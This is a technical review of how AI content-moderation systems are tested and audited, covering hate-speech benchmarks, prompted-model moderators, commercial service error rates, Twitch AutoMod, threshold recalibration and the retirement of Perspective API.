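Some labels are debatable too. One test set shows raw meat at a market, followed by anatomical models of organs in a laboratory. It is labeled harmless, but MiShield flagged it. Another shows raw meat at a butcher's counter, followed by men in lab coats examining mannequins. It is labeled harmful for implying human butchery, but MiShield passed it. Many moderators would probably allow both. Annotators who reviewed MiShield's verdicts on 200 test sets agreed with 88% of them.

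A platform would also face many false positives. If 1% of multi-image posts were harmful in this way, about 11% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct at the rates in the test, and about 3% of Claude's. The real figures could be higher, because ordinary holiday albums are presumably easier to recognize as harmless than the harmless sets in the test, or lower, because harm of this kind may be much rarer than 1%.

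*ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, tested combinations of text and images. Its 2,100 items pair words and pictures that are each harmless alone. Telling jokes is harmless, for example, but a picture can place the jokes at a funeral. In a pilot test, moderation services and safety models, including services that accept text and images together, detected much less of this implicit harm than of explicit harm. As with the image sets, limited coverage may explain part of the gap, because the items include health misinformation and breaches of professional ethics, which many services do not list among their harm categories.

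### The same sentence about 125 groups

Testing whether a system treats similar cases alike is easier with text, because a program can replace one word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million English sentences from templates such as "All [group] are criminals". The 125 groups include religions, races, occupations and political camps, and are sometimes named with slurs. Some sentences begin with "some" instead of "all", and most add an incitement, ranging from vague hostility to a call for violence.

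Of these sentences, 958,500 were hateful, or 7,668 for each group. The others were positive or neutral and served as a check on false positives. Every group appeared with the same hateful phrases, so any difference in a system's average scores for two groups must come from the groups' names.

The researchers tested seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four prompted models. The table leaves out Mistral Large, a prompted model with an average of 0.797.

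| System | Average score, all hateful sentences | Average, "woke people" | Average, "Christians" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.583–0.714 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.583–0.714 | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.583–0.714 | 0.417 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.588 |

The systems' highest and lowest averages differ by 0.526 for identical sentences about "woke people" and by 0.382 for identical sentences about "Christians". Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the choice of system largely determines what counts as hate speech.

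The endpoints' scores measure confidence, however, while the prompted models rated severity from 1 to 10, where 5 meant moderate hate speech and 10 meant extreme. If the researchers converted these ratings to the 0–1 scale in the usual way, GPT-4o's average of 0.569 corresponds to about 6 out of 10. GPT-4o could have been certain that a sentence was hateful and still have rated it 6 because it was not extreme. Some of the difference between GPT-4o's 0.569 and Mistral's 0.943 therefore comes from comparing severity with confidence.

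A high average isn't necessarily a good result either. The hateful phrases include "are too sensitive" as well as "are animals", and many platforms would allow the first. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's endpoint spans 0.014, compared with 0.747 for OpenAI's. Mistral's endpoint is consistent, but it gave almost the same score to very different sentences, so a platform could hardly use its scores to decide which posts a moderator should review first.

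Comparing groups within a single system avoids the problem of different scales. OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.814 for "Christians" and 0.417 for "woke people", although the accusations were the same. OpenAI could be applying its policy correctly, since its hate category does not protect being woke. Perspective API, whose score measures toxicity and does not depend on a protected attribute, gave the two groups averages only 0.08 apart. OpenAI's scores would poorly suit a platform that wants to protect political groups as strongly as religious ones, but a platform that protects only legally recognised groups might prefer them.

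The systems' scores differed least for groups that hate speech policies usually protect, and most for interest groups, such as animal rights activists, and groups based on education or class. Average scores were highest for sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769), and lowest for interest groups (0.500). Some of the disagreement is about which groups a policy should cover, and a platform can reduce it by listing the groups it protects. Fasching and Lelkes gave the prompted models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to measure how each model identifies it without one.

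#### The thresholds behind a yes or no

All seven systems return a score, and all but Perspective API also return a verdict on whether to flag the text. Fasching and Lelkes compared scores with verdicts to estimate the threshold at which each of these six systems begins to flag hate speech. Mistral's endpoint flagged sentences that scored above 0.629, and the threshold for OpenAI's endpoint appeared to be 0.40. Neither company had documented these values.

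A developer who relies on the ready-made verdict adopts a threshold they did not choose. If a sentence scored 0.5 on both endpoints, one would flag it as a violation and the other would not. OpenAI's average score for "woke people", 0.417, is very close to its threshold, so a small change in scoring could reverse many verdicts on sentences about that group. Developers can instead ignore the verdict and set their own threshold on the score.

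Each endpoint used the same threshold for every group, but the prompted models did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain severe slurs, whatever score they gave it. Mistral Large started flagging sentences about Christians at scores of around 0.4 and those about Asians at around 0.5. A prompted model generates both the score and the verdict, so the verdict may not follow from the score by a consistent rule. If a developer wants both, it is safer to compute the verdict from the score in ordinary code.

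Each prompted model still gave almost perfectly consistent answers. The researchers tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences and repeated each request ten times, and every model had a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where 1 is complete agreement. On UnsafeBench, however, the wording of the prompt made a large difference to GPT-4V. The template sentences leave little to interpret, while many UnsafeBench images are ambiguous even to people, so a platform shouldn't expect the same stability on difficult posts.

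#### Praise that contains a slur

The positive sentences are a better test of context, because they can praise a group while using a slur for it. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores from 0.86 to 1.0, while OpenAI's endpoint gave 0.02 to 0.14. The slur evidently determined Claude's scores, and OpenAI's endpoint gave more weight to the praise.

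Either response can be right. A platform that bans slurs outright would want these sentences flagged, but one that lets people reclaim slurs for their own group would need to know who wrote them, and the test provides no author.

The systems' scores also differed on praise for hateful groups. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but a platform that forbids praise for hate groups would count the low scores as misses. Mistral's endpoint was more clearly wrong on positive sentences about blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers, where its scores averaged more than 0.1. Most of the other systems stayed below 0.02 on positive sentences without slurs.

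Another experiment included the missing information about each post's author. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, tested models on simulated social media posts that varied in their use of slurs, the user's demographic group and other features. The models received a written hate speech policy, and the study compared their judgments with those of 1,854 people. Larger, more advanced models took context into account and came close to the human judgments, although demographic biases remained widespread. A related study of GPT-4o, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that the model recognised the norms around marginalised groups' use of reclaimed slurs. A prompted model can thus use information about a post's author if the platform includes it in the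 request.

#### What template sentences cannot show

Fasching and Lelkes's test measures disagreement between systems rather than error. Nobody labelled the sentences according to a particular platform's policy, so the results don't show which system is most accurate. At the time of publication, the researchers were planning a comparison with human perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

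The test also uses templated sentences, which people rarely write. It contains no coded language, new slang, misspellings or conversation, all common ways to hide hate. It covers only English and has no images, although several of the systems accept them. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences with slurs, so its averages are less reliable than those of the other systems. Newer versions have replaced several of the prompted models, but OpenAI still offers the same omni-moderation model, so the findings about it are more likely to hold today.

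### Adding and removing swear words

A system that has learned to associate swearing with hate will flag "The fucking train is late again" and may miss a politely worded attack on a minority. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this using HateCheck, a collection of short hateful and harmless examples designed to test specific abilities. They masked the swear words in some sentences and added swear words to others. They tested Perspective API, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's safety model.

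Adding a swear word to harmless sentences greatly reduced accuracy because the models began classifying them as hateful. The drops were larger for larger models. Masking the swear words in harmless sentences raised accuracy, often to nearly 100%.

The results for hateful sentences are harder to interpret because masking profanity can also make a sentence less hateful, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. All the systems detected less hate after the masking, and Perspective API's accuracy fell most, but some of the changed classifications may have been correct. Adding profanity to hateful sentences that had none made little difference to the language models' results, which suggests that they respond to the meaning of an attack as well as its vocabulary.

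Llama Guard 3 was the most robust system overall. Its specialised training probably helped it separate swearing from hate, although its successor did very badly on Lv and colleagues' image sets. Asking the general models to reason before answering helped the larger ones but often made the smaller ones worse. The instructions may have partly contributed to the decline, because they told the models to check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful.

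HateDay showed the same pattern in real posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), among the 0.5% of tweets that detectors scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. A platform that allows swearing should therefore include plenty of harmless swearing in its own test set, whichever kind of system it plans to use.

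### Changing the instructions instead of the post

With prompted models, researchers can also keep the posts the same and vary the instructions.

Civelli and colleagues tested whether a political persona changes which posts a model flags as hateful. They had models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 fictional people and selected the personas with the most extreme answers. They then had the models use these personas to judge 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that people had labelled hateful. With left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 61% of the attacks on left-wingers and 63% of those on right-wingers. With right-wing personas, it flagged 41% and 76%, respectively.

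By contrast, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more attacks on every group when given a left-wing persona, so the persona changed how strict the model was without making it favor the persona's political side. In a separate test, the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-32B flagged between 45% and 53% of the same memes, depending on the persona's politics.

A prompt might describe the moderator as working for a religious charity or a conservative news forum, perhaps only to set the tone. That description could change the verdicts in a similar way to an explicit instruction to be partisan, which no sensible platform would give. Developers can test for this by removing the description and running the same posts again.

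#### Does a new definition change the verdict?

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how far a new policy text changes a prompted model's verdicts. They had nine language models judge posts and comments from five collections, each with its own definition of toxicity or hate speech, but gave the models definitions from other collections. For example, a model might judge news comments by a definition written for online games, where any disruptive behaviour counts as toxic.

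Narrow definitions, which require an attack on a protected group, lowered the share of posts the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definition raised it by 13. Average accuracy was 82.0% with the right definition and between 76.4% and 82.6% with the wrong ones. One wrong definition did slightly better than the right one, possibly because the annotators had not followed their own definition exactly.

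The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether or not the definition fitted the posts. This is reasonable in one sense, since a model has no information about which policy the developer meant to send. But a developer who pastes in an outdated policy can't expect low confidence scores to reveal the mistake.

Better instructions also left most errors uncorrected. Casanova and colleagues first gave the models only the name of the task, then added definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. These additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors, but only 21% of those in which a model had been more than 90% confident. They also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, and adding the right definition raised average accuracy by only about 2 points.

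Rewording a policy can therefore make a model stricter or more lenient overall without correcting its mistakes on particular posts. None of the nine models is among the most capable today, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely. The tests used only text, so they don't show how well a multimodal model adapts to a new rule about images.

Casanova and colleagues suggest a check that a developer can run before labelling any posts. The developer asks each candidate model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measures how similar the answer is to the platform's definition. Models with more similar answers tended to be more accurate at identifying toxic content, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the datasets. This correlation is strong enough to help shortlist models but too weak to replace a test on labelled posts.

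*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested two small open models on 3,728 HateCheck sentences under seven definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but it wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless sentences under a definition based on Reddit's policy and 47% under one based on Croatian criminal law. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern. It flagged the fewest harmless sentences under the Croatian definition but missed 18% of the hateful ones, compared with 3% under the Reddit definition. A policy text that works well with one model can fail with another.

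Both models often flagged sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful", and no definition solved this problem. Several definitions explicitly exempted quoted or condemned hate, which helped, but Llama still classified only 34% of these sentences correctly with the best definition, and 3% with the worst.

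## Independent audits and how long their results hold

An independent audit tests a moderation service as its customers receive it, including any filters the provider hasn't documented. Auditors usually can't inspect the model's weights or training data, so they send the service content and study only its answers. They can measure how often the service is wrong, but they have to infer why. They also can't see whether the provider has changed the model since the test, which limits how long the results stay useful.

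### Five commercial text services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million English text queries to five services between March and August 2024. The services were OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The researchers ran three experiments and repeated the first two after a few months, with consistent results.

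At least two of the services already ran on large language models, Google's on a fine-tuned version of PaLM 2 and OpenAI's on GPT. Perspective API used models derived from BERT, a much smaller and older language model. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose which models their services used. The OpenAI model in the audit accepted only text and was the predecessor of omni-moderation, so the results don't show how accurate OpenAI's current service is.

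#### Error rates

In the first experiment, the researchers compared the services' answers with the labels in four datasets. Two, ToxiGen and SBIC, focus on implicit hate, which attacks a group through stereotypes or insinuation, without slurs. A typical example links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Language models wrote much of ToxiGen, while people wrote SBIC. The other two contain mostly explicit abuse, in long comments (Civil Comments) and short posts (HateXplain).

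The paper's error rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen contradict its accuracy figure. A miss rate of 33.2% and a false positive rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of about 81% on a balanced dataset, but the paper lists 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit of four of the same services by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives a miss rate of 56.0% and a false positive rate of 33.2%, which don't match that accuracy either. A miss rate of 56.0% and a false positive rate of 3.32% reproduce both the accuracy and the F1 score in the later paper, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. The table uses these corrected values.

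| Service | ToxiGen: ROC AUC | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: acceptable texts flagged | Civil Comments: ROC AUC | Civil Comments: abusive texts missed | Civil Comments: acceptable texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.87 | 56% | 3% | 0.87 | 26% | 17% |
| Perspective API | 0.83 | 75% | 1% | 0.97 | 21% | 3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.79 | 52% | 7% | 0.97 | 8% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 0.67 | 64% | 16% | 0.82 | 28% | 20% |
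| Google | 0.65 | 36% | 39% | 0.67 | 2% | 58% |

OpenAI's service was the best at ranking ToxiGen's hateful sentences above the acceptable ones, but it still missed more than half of the hateful ones. Perspective API ranked them second best and missed three quarters. Both wrongly flagged very few acceptable sentences, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate with a moderate increase in wrongly flagged sentences. Hartmann and colleagues take gaps like these as a sign that badly set thresholds cause some of the errors.

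However, no single threshold would have worked for every dataset. OpenAI's service had the same ROC AUC on HateXplain as on ToxiGen (0.87), but on HateXplain it missed only 9% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 41% of the acceptable ones. The same threshold was too high for the implicit hate in ToxiGen and too low for the short, crude posts in HateXplain. Developers who use a provider's scores therefore need to set thresholds using posts from their own platform.

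Amazon and Perspective API clearly did best on Civil Comments, but they may have had an advantage, since Jigsaw both makes Perspective API and published that dataset. In the earlier audit, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained its service on Jigsaw's comments too, because its result was nearly perfect. Amazon also made the fewest errors on SBIC, so familiar test data can't explain all of its success. It missed 25% of the hateful texts in SBIC and wrongly flagged 13% of the acceptable ones, while Perspective API missed 55% and wrongly flagged 22%.

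#### Why Google's service flagged so much

Google's service wrongly flagged 39% to 77% of the acceptable texts, depending on the dataset. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them acceptable, it flagged 385. The service's ROC AUC was 0.52 to 0.67 on the four datasets, not far above chance, so a low threshold isn't the only explanation for these errors.

The way the auditors used Google's service may have contributed to its false positives. Besides insults and toxicity, the service scores texts for topics such as religion, health, finance, politics and weapons, according to the paper's appendix. For each text, the auditors took the highest score among the categories they thought best matched the dataset. If they included religion, a neutral sentence about Judaism would count as flagged for hate. The words that contributed most to the false positives included "tax", "weapon"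 and "Hindu", which would fit this explanation. In the auditors' earlier audit, however, the high rate persisted with different combinations of categories, though they couldn't entirely rule out an error of their own.

Either way, the results don't support the idea that using a large language model is enough to make a moderation service accurate. Of the two services known to use one, OpenAI's was the best at ranking implicit hate and Google's was the worst.

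#### Swapping the name of the group

Differences in error rates between groups can be misleading if the sentences about one group are harder to judge. In their second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues therefore changed only the group named in each sentence. They used 34 pairs of terms for a marginalised and a dominant group, such as Muslim and Christian. This produced 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from real HateXplain posts. Unlike Fasching and Lelkes's template sentences, the real posts include the slang and awkward phrasing that moderation services have to handle.

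For each pair, the researchers subtracted the score of the sentence about the marginalised group from the score of the sentence about the dominant one. In the paper's example, "Being Christian is fun" scores 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" scores 0.42, so the difference is −0.06. A negative difference means that naming the marginalised group makes a sentence score as more hateful.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on every service, by an average of 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". With a threshold of 0.5, a service would allow a harmless sentence about straight people that scores 0.30 but flag the same sentence about gay people if it scored 0.24 higher. Differences were small for women and Black people. Sentences about Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences about white people, which could mean that the services miss more hate against Latino people.

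OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Amazon's showed the most, with large differences for Muslims and Jews in sentences that were not hateful, even though it had made few errors on two of the datasets. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this bias. The disability data had only 31 pairs, too few to support a conclusion.

#### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

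The third experiment used SHAP to measure how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. SHAP hides words in different combinations and records how the score changes. Suppose only two words in a sentence matter. The score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the first visible, 0.2 with only the second visible and 0.8 with both visible. The first word adds 0.4 when the second is hidden and 0.6 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the second word, and together the two contributions account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

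The number of combinations grows quickly with sentence length. Hartmann and colleagues applied the method only to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain, and this still took more than a million queries. They found that group names, such as "gay", "Jews" and "Muslim", often pushed acceptable text over the threshold. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped hateful text get through.

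Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the mistakes (928 false positives and 1,086 misses) and sorted them by type. The table gives the main types of false positive as a share of each service's total.

| Type of text wrongly flagged | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Neutral text that names a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
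| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Hateful after all, in the researchers' view | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |

All five services wrongly flagged some counter-speech (speech that challenges hate, often by quoting it), and three wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs. These mistakes can silence the people a hate speech policy is supposed to protect.

The percentages are shares of each service's mistakes, not error rates, so they can't show which service handles such speech best. Google flagged so much ordinary text that reclaimed slurs may have made up only a tiny part of its false positives, so its 0% doesn't mean that it recognised them. To compare the services, a tester would need to run each one on the same set of counter-speech and reclaimed slurs and count how much it flags.

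Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. Another 8% to 15% referred to a group by an unusual name or paraphrase that the service apparently didn't recognise. The researchers also judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses weren't hateful. Their agreement with each other was moderate to substantial, with a kappa of about 0.6, so a different pair of readers would have produced somewhat different percentages.

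### Twitch's AutoMod

A platform's own moderation tool is harder to audit than a commercial service, because testers would normally have to post hate speech where other users could see it. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) avoided this on the live-streaming platform Twitch by creating streams that only they could view. Twitch gives streamers a tool called AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold suspicious chat messages for a moderator. The researchers set its filters for discrimination and slurs to the strictest level.

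The researchers used three bots. The first posted messages in the chat, the second recorded the messages that appeared, and the third received Twitch's notices about messages that AutoMod had held, including the reason. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they tested more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages, most of them with slurs, reached neither the second nor the third bot, probably because another Twitch filter had removed them before AutoMod could check them.

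| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages. On DynaHate, it flagged hateful and acceptable messages equally often, which is no better than chance. The SBIC result is more worrying for ordinary users because real people wrote those messages and every annotator had called them offensive.

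#### Dependence on slurs

To test whether AutoMod relied on slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages it had missed and replaced each group's neutral name with a slur. AutoMod then caught all 110. The messages were already hostile before the change, so AutoMod's decisions apparently depended little on their meaning.

AutoMod also blocked many acceptable messages. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when a user clearly means them in an empowering way or as a term of endearment. The researchers picked 20 sensitive terms that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences on a middle setting and 98.5% on the strictest one. The researchers built this small set around words likely to cause wrongful blocks, so these rates don't apply to harmless messages in general. In the main test, AutoMod blocked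 16% of harmless messages. But the higher rates may be closer to what users experience when a streamer's chat often discusses sexuality or disability.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod uses the surrounding conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when they appeared alone, and the same 35 when 100 harmless messages appeared between them. The researchers conclude that AutoMod does not use the conversation. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even a system that read the whole chat should have made the same decisions. A better test would add messages that change the meaning of the offensive ones, such as a question that an offensive message answers.

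#### Prompted models on the same task

Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open language models of 2 to 70 billion parameters and asked them to judge messages. The models' recall was 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.24 for AutoMod in the same test. Their F1 scores were 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 for AutoMod.

This is strong evidence that a prompted model can recognise much more text-based hate than a specialised tool on a major platform. The published figures imply that the models' flags were also correct more often, about 66% to 80% of the time compared with 58% for AutoMod, so the models weren't just stricter. Precision would be far lower for all of them in a live chat where hate is rare, and generative models may be too slow for live chat. The faster decision models of autumn 2026 weren't available for the test.

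### Images and other languages

The audits of the five services and of AutoMod used only English text. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found that altered images could change the decisions of three commercial services, and it advises platforms to use such services as one layer among several.

For other languages, the clearest outside evidence concerns Perspective API, which supports 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of it. In one, Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In the other, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A platform that applied one threshold to all three languages would tend to remove too much German text and miss abuse in Hindi.

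According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the classifiers in Azure Content Moderator support only English, while the newer Azure AI Content Safety is multilingual. The older service could still have returned results for Spanish posts, but Microsoft had not designed its classifiers for them.

OpenAI's older model, the one in the five-service audit, was very weak in Bengali and Marathi as well as Telugu. OpenAI reported that omni-moderation improved AUPRC 5.6 times in Bengali and 4.6 times in Marathi, which implies that the older model scored below 0.18 in Bengali and below 0.22 in Marathi. A platform in Bangladesh would have learned almost nothing about the model's performance in Bengali from its fairly good results in English.

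Omni-moderation did better in ten languages, including Spanish, German and Chinese, than the older model did in English. OpenAI measured this on an internal test set, so outsiders can't repeat the test or see which kinds of abuse it contains. A good average can hide a language in which the service barely works, so a platform with users in several languages should measure recall and false positives separately for each.

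### When a provider changes the model

An audit describes a service at one moment, so OpenAI's warning that score-based policies may need recalibration also applies to audit results. OpenAI had sounded more confident in a 2024 forum announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, which said developers' thresholds "should work very similarly" with later models because the new scores were calibrated.

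Calibration helps, but it can't guarantee stable results, because it doesn't fix how many posts get a particular score. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are violations, and a threshold of 0.7:

| | Posts that score 0.8 | Violations among them | Wrong flags | Score of all other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.06 |
| New model | 110 | 88 | 22 | 0.01 |

Both models are well calibrated, and the new one is much better because it catches 88 of the violations instead of 40. But moderators now have more than twice as many posts to review, and more than twice as many users have an acceptable post flagged. A platform that removes flagged posts automatically would notice the change mainly through complaints.

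At least one developer had trouble with the switch to omni-moderation. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, adharbertwork described checking a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds. The old model had flagged about 10 a day, while the new one flagged about 1,000, and raising the thresholds hadn't solved the problem. This is a single anecdote, and OpenAI had promised stable thresholds only for changes after this one. That promise remains untested because OpenAI still offers the original omni-moderation model.

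#### Recalibrating a threshold

A developer can prepare for a new model by keeping a set of posts that people have labelled under the platform's own policy. The steps are simple:

1. Run the old and the new model on the same labelled posts while both are available.
2. Decide what should stay constant, such as the false positive rate.
3. Choose the new threshold that achieves this. If the set has 5,000 acceptable posts and the platform tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold belongs just below the 50th-highest score among them.
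4. Measure recall at the new threshold, and read the posts on which the two models disagree.
5. Run the new model on a day of live posts without acting on its verdicts, to see how much work it would create.

The developer has to do this for every category, since an upgrade may improve one and worsen another. The developer can also use the same set to detect changes that the provider hasn't announced. If a few hundred fixed posts get nearly the same scores every week and then get different ones, the provider has probably changed something.

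Some providers let developers request a fixed version of a model, or snapshot. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. A snapshot protects developers from silent changes only while the provider keeps it available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave developers six months' notice before shutting down its text-moderation snapshot on October 27, 2025, together with the two names that pointed to the current version.

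### Perspective API's last year

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service, and by 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83 of them, researchers evaluated the API. In another 140, they used it as a measuring tool, for example to filter language models' training data or grade their output. The remaining 18 were critiques.

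Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. It announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce every one. According to the survey, researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark.

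None of the texts had changed. A platform with similar content and a fixed threshold could have seen its flags fall by half overnight and might have mistaken the drop for an improvement in its users' behavior. The new scores may have been more accurate, since slurs and coded language change and a model needs retraining to keep up. But without a record of model versions, outsiders couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in what people wrote.

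Outsiders also discovered that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation. An audit using short sentences would not have revealed this, and a news site with long comments could have missed abuse near the end.

Perspective API has less than a month left. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat an old test or score a new text with Perspective API. To preserve a baseline, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can compare with a successor's scores.

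#### What remains of the five-service audit

Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit also tested services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI has since shut down the model they tested. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. Amazon closed other features to new customers in April 2026, but its *DetectToxicContent* reference still describes toxicity analysis in Comprehend. Amazon doesn't disclose its model version, though, so the 2024 error rates may no longer apply there either.

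The types of error are likely to outlast the exact numbers. Researchers had found that older academic classifiers too often flagged group names, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues then found the same problems in commercial services, and Shukla and colleagues found similar ones in AutoMod. OpenAI still warns that its models may be biased with respect to some demographic attributes. A buyer can use the audit to design a test set, though not to rank today's services. The set could include neutral sentences about many groups, replies that quote hate, reclaimed slurs, and hostile text with no offensive words.

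### Keeping the model

A platform can avoid some of these problems by running a model itself, either its own trained classifier or an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

| | Can the provider change the model? | Can the provider withdraw it? | How long can a tester repeat an old test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, current version | Yes, possibly without notice | Yes | Until the next change |
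| Hosted service, fixed snapshot | Not if the provider keeps its promise | Yes | Until the snapshot closes |
| Model that the platform holds | No | No, once the platform has a copy | As long as the platform keeps the files |

Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new research projects, for reasons that also apply to platforms. If a user appeals a removal after a year, the platform can run the same model on the same post and compare the results. Auditors can test a copy without paying per query or facing rate limits, and can examine the model's internal workings.

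To reproduce a prompted model's verdicts, a platform needs the weights, the written policy, the rest of the prompt and settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words. Hartmann and colleagues observe that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than providers have tracked models. A platform that edits its prompt every few weeks without saving the old versions will have the same difficulty reproducing earlier results as Perspective API's users, even though nobody else has changed its model.

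A fixed model also goes out of date. A classifier trained in 2024 won't recognise a slur that became common in 2026 unless the surrounding words make its meaning clear. Its results on new posts will get worse without any change in its results on an old test set, so a platform needs to keep adding recent posts to its tests. A prompted model is easier to update for new slurs because a developer can add them to the policy.

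The platform also has to run the servers, fix faults and decide when to retrain, which a provider would otherwise do. A small forum may reasonably prefer a free endpoint and accept that its thresholds will need occasional attention. It should then save the date, model name and raw scores with each decision, because it may not be able to obtain them again.

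## What platforms report from use

A platform that has run a screening system for months has evidence that no benchmark or outside audit can supply. This includes how the system handles the real mix of posts, most of them harmless, how users change their wording to get past it, what the system costs, and how many users win their appeals.

Outsiders can rarely check what a platform says about its automated moderation, because they can't see the posts it removed and nobody has a full list of the violations it missed. The platform also chooses which figures to publish. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms have often refused to give details of their automated moderation or made misleading statements about it.

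Some published figures can be mistaken for accuracy rates. In 2018, as EFF recalls, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any human saw it. That percentage covers only removed posts. If AI had flagged 990 of 1,000 removed posts first, the figure would be 99% whether Facebook had missed ten terrorist posts or ten thousand, and even if most of the removed posts were innocent. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen later leaked suggest that wrongful removal was a real problem in Arabic. EFF reports that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, which presumably means that 77% of their Arabic deletions were mistakes.

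PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* cites an analysis of the EU database in which software made 97% of the detections of possible violations on major platforms. This newer figure has the same limits, because it measures how much platforms rely on automation, not how accurate their detectors are.

### TikTok's two-stage system

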